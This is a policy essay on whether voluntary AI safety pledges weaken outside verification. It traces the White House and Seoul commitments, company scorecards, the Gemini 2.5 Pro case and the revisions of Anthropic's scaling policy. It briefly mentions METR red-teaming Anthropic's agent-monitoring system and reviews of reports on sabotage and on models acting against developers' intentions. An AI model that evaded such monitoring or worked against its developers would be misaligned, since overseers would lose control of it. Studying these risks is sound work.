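# Do voluntary safety commitments by AI developers weaken external verification?

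## Safety pledges, outside checks and how one could affect the other

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary AI safety accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. The same day, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill that would have required developers of the most capable AI models to give a federal board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.

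Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported both events in one story. Whether they were connected is a small part of an older question about how safety pledges affect outside checks. When seven companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether these would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". It is also unclear whether such promises help or hinder the inspectors, auditors, journalists, academics and competitors who examine AI companies from outside.

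A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise by a company or a state about its own conduct that no law requires. Breaking one carries no legal penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that companies can therefore stay out, sign and do nothing, carry out part of the promise, or carry it out in a way that nobody can confirm. They also see an advantage in letting companies try different ways of meeting the same goal without having to minimise their legal risk.

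Many of the pledges about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) take the form of a safety framework, a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had such a framework in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

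Most frameworks work roughly the same way. The company names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without further protection. It then runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and limits what users can get out of the model. OpenAI, for instance, sets one threshold at the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and promises not to release a model with that ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

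All twelve also provide for revision by the company itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI, rates the companies' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design in its sample, for several reasons, including this one.

### Who does the checking

External verification means checking by people who do not answer to the party they check and who can report what they find. Much of what AI companies call oversight meets only part of that definition.

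A developer's own staff do most of the safety checking. They have the best access, but they answer to the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) identify two problems with this in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI developers. Staff may fail to foresee how outsiders will use or misuse a model. The company also judges the safety of products it wants to release, which puts safety teams under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Self-checking can be careful and honest, but it is not external verification, and a technical certificate does not change that. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains in its account of industry self-regulation that some attestations are meaningful only if a trusted third party verifies them.

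Companies also invite outside evaluators to test their systems. In March 2026, for example, METR announced that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such evaluators don't work for the company and can make some information public, but the company can decline to invite them again. Brundage and colleagues note that this access usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. How far it counts as external verification depends on those terms, especially on who decides what the evaluator may publish.

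Unlike an invited evaluator, a hired auditor checks a company's conduct and records against a stated standard and reaches a judgement. Under the September accord, the signatories are to hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditor may see far more than an invited evaluator, since an audit can cover records, staff interviews and decisions as well as models. But an auditor who finds too many problems may lose next year's contract, so without protections a hired auditor is only partly independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company, and a search for other ways to pay for audits.

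Only an authority with a legal right of access fully meets the definition by design. It needs no invitation, and the company cannot end its mandate. The bill that Cruz blocked would have created such an authority, an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Legal power does not guarantee a good inspection, because an agency may have too few people who understand the models. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want private auditors as well as regulators.

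Work by journalists, academics and competitors also counts as external verification, because they are independent and can usually publish what they like. But most of them see only what a company makes public or what leaks.

### How a pledge could reduce checking

The route that researchers have studied most runs through legislators. If companies already promise much of what a law would demand, a legislator has less reason to spend effort on the law, and voters and activists have less reason to ask for it. Forestalling is the term for a pledge that makes a law or rule less likely. (Political scientists say that private regulation "preempts" public regulation. Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, is a different matter, and a live dispute of its own in American AI policy.)

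Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model self-regulation as a game between a firm, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. When the regulator is active, the firm restrains itself to prevent public rules. Without an active regulator, it restrains itself only to prevent or end a boycott. A firm can therefore forestall regulation only when there is a real threat of it, which is easy to forget when a pledge is made and no law follows. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that pledges lower the demand for rules. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, found that modest environmental programmes did so among voters, activists and officials, but only when nearly all companies in an industry had joined.

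Pledges could also change where inspectors go. An agency with more sites than inspectors has to choose which to visit, and a company that has joined a safety programme looks like a lower risk. Sending inspectors elsewhere makes sense if careful companies are the ones that join, but if careless companies join to avoid scrutiny, the agency ends up sending fewer inspectors to the sites that most need them.

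A pledge can also reassure the press and the public. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The lulling effect is a similar worry in arms control, that an agreement leaves the states that sign it less watchful than they should be. Reassurance would be especially damaging to a voluntary pledge, because public attention is most of what holds a company to it. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford argues that backsliding can bring public outrage and government action, but only if governments and people are paying attention.

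Rivals are the last group, and the least certain. They have the expertise to recognise a dubious safety claim and a commercial motive to expose it. Trump said of the accord's signatories that "they're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A joint pledge may instead give them a shared reputation to protect, so that an accusation against one signatory embarrasses them all. But it could also encourage the policing Trump described. Wildeford describes safety pledges as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that cuts corners gains an advantage over those that do not, and a company that is paying to keep its word has a good reason to report a competitor that isn't.

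### How a pledge could increase checking

Once a company has made a pledge, its critics can quote it instead of arguing about what the company ought to do. Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and looked for evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. Their work also showed the limits of using a pledge as a standard. Much of the wording was too vague to score without further criteria, and the researchers counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it scored zero for it.

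Courts might use the same standard. Wildeford points out that judges in negligence cases often ask what similar companies normally do. If most developers adopt a precaution that began as a pledge, and experts agree that it is sound, a developer without it becomes easier to sue. A lawsuit can then force the company to release evidence, even if no pledge required it to.

Pledges also give outsiders documents to check. When a company promises to publish its safety rules, test results or models' limitations, outsiders can compare what it publishes with a rival's documents, with last year's version and with what the company went on to do. They can also notice when a clause has been removed. METR could compare twelve companies' frameworks only because the companies had written them down.

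Legislators can also turn a pledge into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Companies had begun to write such frameworks voluntarily two years earlier. The September accord includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Wildeford thinks pledges normally come before laws, as in aviation, where airlines first adopted safety practices through their own associations and federal rules were later based on them. Voluntary adoption gives legislators some evidence that a rule is workable. But Wildeford worries about AI's speed, since aviation had decades for this process.

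The same pledge could weaken some outside checks and strengthen others. For example, it could make a legislature less likely to act while giving reporters more to investigate. Whether pledges weaken verification therefore has to be assessed separately for each kind of checker.

### What would show erosion

A pledge erodes external verification if there is less verification than there would have been had the company not made the pledge. Critics of pledges often raise three points that do not establish this.

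A weak pledge may not reduce how much inspectors and legislators scrutinize a company, and a pledge that nobody believes can hardly have reassured anyone. A broken pledge is evidence about the company's conduct. If outsiders caught the breach, it is also evidence that someone was still checking.

The failure of an AI safety bill in the Senate on 29 September is poor evidence that a pledge prevented a law, because the bill's chances were already poor before anyone signed the accord. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had asked to pass the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for Congress to act before the November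 elections was "essentially shut". On the morning of the 29th, hours before the White House released the accord, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that negotiations between the parties had stalled. Cruz's stated objections were that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that a federal standard also had to deal with state laws. He may have had other reasons, and the accord may still affect what Congress does next.

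Better evidence would need a comparison. Researchers can tell a randomly chosen group of people about a pledge and see whether they ask for less regulation than people who were not told. They can also use inspection records to see whether visits to companies that joined a programme fell relative to visits to similar companies that stayed out, although the joiners may have been different from the start. Where quantitative data cannot help, archives sometimes can. A memo from the time in which an official cites a pledge as the reason to cancel an inspection or drop a bill is stronger evidence than a politician's later praise for industry.

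The same comparisons could count against the claim that pledges erode outside checks if they showed that checking held steady or rose among developers that pledged, or that a decline began before the pledge. Other evidence against it would be cases where outsiders used a pledge's text to uncover a breach they would otherwise have missed, or where a legislature built on a pledge to create a right of access.

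External verification can weaken even as the number of audits rises, because one kind of check can replace another. For example, Congress might never create a board with legal access because companies already hire their own auditors.

Weaker outside checks are not always a loss. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, note that self-regulation can be cheaper than the government regulation it crowds out, though the benefits may be smaller and depend on a genuine effort by the companies. In the published version of Egorov and Harstad's model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. If a pledge makes a company safer, some reduction in checking might be acceptable, but outsiders still need some checking to find out whether the pledge has had that effect.

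It is hard to compare AI developers that have made voluntary safety commitments with similar developers that have not, because few of the latter remain. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and four more have joined since, by METR's count. Environmental and workplace regulators have much longer records, which cover both sites that joined a voluntary programme and comparable sites that did not.

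## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul pledges of 2024

Few developers remain outside the pledges, so most of the evidence from the AI industry comes from tracking particular promises and who checked them. Two sets of promises are old enough to track this way: the White House pledges of July 2023 and the Seoul pledges of May 2024.

### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find out how it fails or could be misused. The companies also promised to make AI-generated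 audio and images identifiable, publish reports on what major new models can and cannot do, research harms to society such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Some of the pledges gave outsiders a role. Independent experts would help with red-teaming, researchers could claim bounties for finding flaws, and anyone could read the published reports. But the companies would choose the experts, and no outsider gained a right to inspect anything. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies had not said how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside testers would see the final version or an earlier one. The White House also set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their pledges, which Wang and colleagues consider the main flaw in the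 design.

The July text was also narrow in scope. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already on the market, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than the industry's best without having to publish a report on it. When the second group of companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model.

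The Seoul pledges were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed the sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and Mistral from France.

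Two paragraphs of the Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), cover disclosure and the role of outsiders. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. They are to share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess their models' risks and their adherence to their own frameworks. A company with no outside checking could keep that promise by admitting it. The companies also reserve the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons.

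### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen signatories on their 30 indicators using documents the companies published by the end of 2024. They read blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

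The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed about a year after the others. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that joined in September averaged 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. If so, a high score is poor evidence that the pledges changed a company's behavior.

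Even the 53% is somewhat flattering. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Scores were much lower on the promises that matter most to outside checkers:

- Eight of the sixteen companies had published evidence of external red-teaming.
- Five had published safety evaluations. All sixteen had reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.
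- Eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government. They did so through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

Security of model weights had the lowest score under both of the averages the paper reports. The summary gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, while the results section gives 22.9%. The averages differ because the summary counts Palantir among the zeros, while the detailed table gives it full marks.

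Scoring of this kind works well when what a company publishes is what it promised, since anyone can read a safety evaluation or see whether a bounty programme covers AI systems. It works badly for pledges such as a programme to detect insider threats, which a company may keep secret for security reasons. A company that scores one on this pledge has described its programme convincingly, but nobody outside the company has checked whether the programme would detect a theft.

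The researchers also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that companies controlled their own scores. They gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues want companies to publish a progress report six months after a pledge, partly to show what they did differently because of it.

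### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead assesses whether companies' safety practices are good enough. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, one of them based on the Seoul commitments. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

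Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta had improved since the previous edition, in winter 2025, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had done worse. The companies did worst on existential safety, which includes their plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The institute's summary gives C- as the highest grade in that category, but its table shows none higher than D+.

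Four companies appear in both studies. Among them, OpenAI scored 83.3% on the White House promises and a C in the Index, while Meta scored 66.7% and a D+. The studies are about eighteen months apart, so the companies may have changed in between. A company can also keep most of a modest set of promises and still fall well short of what a panel of experts considers safe.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic made its change in a revision of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These changes concern the strongest promise in the Seoul text, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. Because the signatories had reserved the right to revise their approach,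 outsiders can show more easily that a company has weakened a promise than that it has broken one.

It was easier to judge whether companies had met the deadline for publishing a framework. Sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul as Zhipu, still hadn't published one. The institute also urged Mistral to publish a full framework. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, which suggests that at least eight of the twenty signatories had missed the deadline by most of a year.

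The grades warrant some caution. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, as Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the panel members disagreed. The finding about weakened pledges depends less on the panel's judgement, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

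### How critics used the pledges

Some journalists returned to the pledges later, which is some evidence against the idea that pledges make journalists and campaigners lose interest. A year after the White House announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and six replied. The Index also brought the subject back into the news, as the study covered in WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a radio segment that an NPR member station carried in July 2026.

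Scores can also help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that rated technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen examined internal documents, interviewed people from companies and civil society groups, and concluded that the index had given social movements clear and newsworthy information.

The most detailed case of critics using a pledge concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about safety tests. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, because the release was "experimental". The campaign group PauseAI later compiled a timeline, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

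Reporters at Fortune (2025) then compared the release with Google's earlier promises, including those made in Seoul. Google told them it had tested the model before release, but did not answer their questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had been involved. Google published a model card on 16 April. Twelve days later it added a mention of "third party external testers", without naming them.

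In July, the government answered a written question in Parliament about Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)).

Sixty British lawmakers went further on 29 August, accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). They based their complaint on paragraph VIII and asked Google to treat any model open to the public as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and identify each model's outside testers (PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The letter now has 63 signatories, including peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.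 PauseAI's volunteers recruited signatories by emailing their own representatives.

Google eventually said that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after the public release. Reporters had been trying to find this out since April, and the pledge probably helped them get the answer. Paragraph VIII gave them a specific reason to ask who outside Google had tested the model, though they might well have noticed the missing model card without it. The paragraph also meant that lawmakers did not have to argue that Google owed the public an answer.

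The wording also gave Google some latitude. Paragraph VIII has no deadline, and it does not clearly require an explanation for each new model. The signatories did not define "deploy", so the lawmakers and Google could disagree about whether an "experimental" release counted. The critics obtained only information about testing, months late, and nobody gained new access to the model itself.

These cases show that pledges can prompt scrutiny, but they cannot show whether scrutiny increased overall. Answering that would require counting safety stories about companies before and after they signed. Looking only at published criticism will miss any reassuring effect, because it excludes stories that editors dropped after reading a pledge.

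### The pledges and the laws that followed

The White House called the 2023 pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations covered substantially the same issues. When the second group of companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action".

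Some supporters of the Seoul commitments hoped for the same. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, told the UK government that agreement on basic standards "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

Others expected pledges to take the place of laws, and not all of them objected. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a favourable commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that guidelines "could ease the pressure" for top-down control if companies follow them in good faith. The AI Now Institute's *What Normal Americans, Not AI Companies, Want for AI* describes something similar as an industry tactic, in which companies that think regulation is inevitable support some measures to "preempt bolder reform".

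The order of events does not clearly support either side. On 30 October 2023, three months after the first pledges, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. The administration evidently did not consider the pledges enough. But the pledges may not have led to the order either, because officials were already drafting it when they announced the pledges, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

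President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' promises remained in place. The promises therefore outlasted a legal duty that had partly overlapped with them.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before either set of pledges, so the pledges cannot have inspired it. They also did not stop the Act from coming into force on 1 August 2024, after both sets had been made.

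California's Senate Bill 1047 is the best candidate for a law that pledges might have blocked. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security, an objection that critics usually raise against pledges.

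Supporters of the bill did use the pledges to argue for it. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that it would require large developers only to do safety testing they had already promised. Others wanted laws because they were disappointed with self-regulation. Harris (2024), who had worked in the technology industry, told a Senate committee twelve days before the veto that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth" and urged Congress to legislate.

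The dates cannot show whether opponents argued that the pledges made SB 1047 unnecessary. Evidence of that would be in their letters to legislators, their testimony and their private lobbying. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on safety frameworks that left out SB 1047's annual audits.

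## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but the companies still decide what it contains. Anthropic has amended or rewritten its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), eight times since publishing it on 19 September 2023. The company keeps a public log of the changes, so outsiders can trace what happened to its best-known promise, to pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

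### How the first versions worked

The original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which matched dangerous abilities with the safeguards Anthropic would need for a model that had them. ASL-3, for example, came to cover models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Such a model needed filters to block dangerous requests and stronger security for its weights. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

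A rule like this works only if tests detect a dangerous ability early. Anthropic therefore set a three-month interval for its evaluations. It also wanted a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even if scaled up sixfold.

Anthropic judged its own compliance. Its staff ran the tests, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, oversaw the policy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added advice from outside experts, but Anthropic still made the decisions and could change the rules. It had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

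### Late tests and a narrower security standard

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and disclosed four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without amending the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

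Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It began tracking the missing test techniques, but it dealt with the other three shortfalls at least partly by changing the policy. For instance, it extended the three-month interval to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse. That may well have been sensible, but conduct that broke the old rule would now comply with the new one. Outsiders knew about the lapse only because Anthropic had told them.

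Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time Anthropic developed models at the current one. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats Anthropic had to defend against, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, which didn't require stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway.

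Anthropic released its first models with ASL-3 safeguards that same month, so it relaxed the standard at about the time it first had to comply. The change was public, but nobody outside the company could tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard.

### Version 3.0 and the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which drops the general promise to pause without adequate safeguards. The new version separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from recommendations for the entire industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

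The gap between the plans and the recommendations is clearest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a leading state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security near the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plans are for ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that an outsider reviews. It makes no guarantee about how safe AI this advanced would be.

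Two new kinds of document partly replaced the old promise. One is a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic can change and grades itself on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists two goals as complete in April 2026. One was to launch a set of security research projects, and the other was to write an internal report on data retention. The report went to the company's leadership, and outsiders cannot check its quality.

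The other is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It describes the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards in place and any departures from earlier practice, and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also considered lists of specific controls for future models too rigid. Writing in a personal capacity, the employee who led the rewrite added that some old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

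The timing could also have a less charitable explanation, that Anthropic moved its limit because it expected to reach it soon. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. However, the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, and denied that high risk from current models had prompted it.

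Critics think a commitment is worth little unless it holds when it is inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi wants companies to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because "that is what commitments are for". He now expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change a threshold, or get around it, if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. If he is right, the published rules are a poor guide to what a company will do in either case.

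GovAI is more sympathetic, preferring honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company will not follow. Outsiders learn more from an open revision than from a quiet breach, but they also lose a standard to check the company against. Under version 2.2, a reporter could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the required safeguards were in place. Under version 3.0, the reporter has to ask whether Anthropic's argument for safety is strong, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

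The best evidence for the new design comes from the Risk Report of August 2026. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons requests had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, which produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious traffic. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming.

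The gap arose under the older, stricter policy, but outsiders could not see it from the published text. They learned of it from a type of report Anthropic introduced when it weakened its promise. Zvi had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because they contained alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. However, both the gap and its discovery depended on Anthropic's own staff, and readers of the report cannot tell what else the staff missed.

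### When Anthropic must accept an outside review

Version 3.0 also set out when Anthropic must have an outsider review a Risk Report. The company has amended the policy four times since:

- Version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and confirmed that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave new powers over external review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic that elects members of its board.
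- Version 3.3, on 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It now covers AI that can stand in for the few experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit.
- Version 3.4, on 8 July, revised the research threshold again and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report. It also reduced the guaranteed readership of the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

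Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether the conclusions are right. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

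Anthropic can cross the research threshold in two ways. The first is to build models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. For example, if computing power and algorithms each contributed a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration. Version 3.4 clarifies that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

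Anthropic picks the reviewers. Under version 3.0 it only had to consult its board and the Trust, but since April the Trust must approve its choices. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The Trust's approval makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, although the Trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance.

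In a mandatory review, at least one reviewer must see each section of the report, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers cannot publish confidential details, such as a model's size or cost, but are otherwise free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

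METR has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), published in October 2025, covered a trial run for the later reports. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report, and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). It then reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

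None of the five appears to have been mandatory, because Anthropic had not yet concluded that any model was highly capable. Zvi noted that when the August report came out, the Trust had not requested a review of it either. The two reviews of that report appeared 67 and 83 days later, and neither covered the section on biological weapons.

The terms also gave Anthropic more control than the RSP allows in a mandatory review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR share its main conclusions about risk.

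Private access still allowed METR to report a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it added that a factor above two was plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

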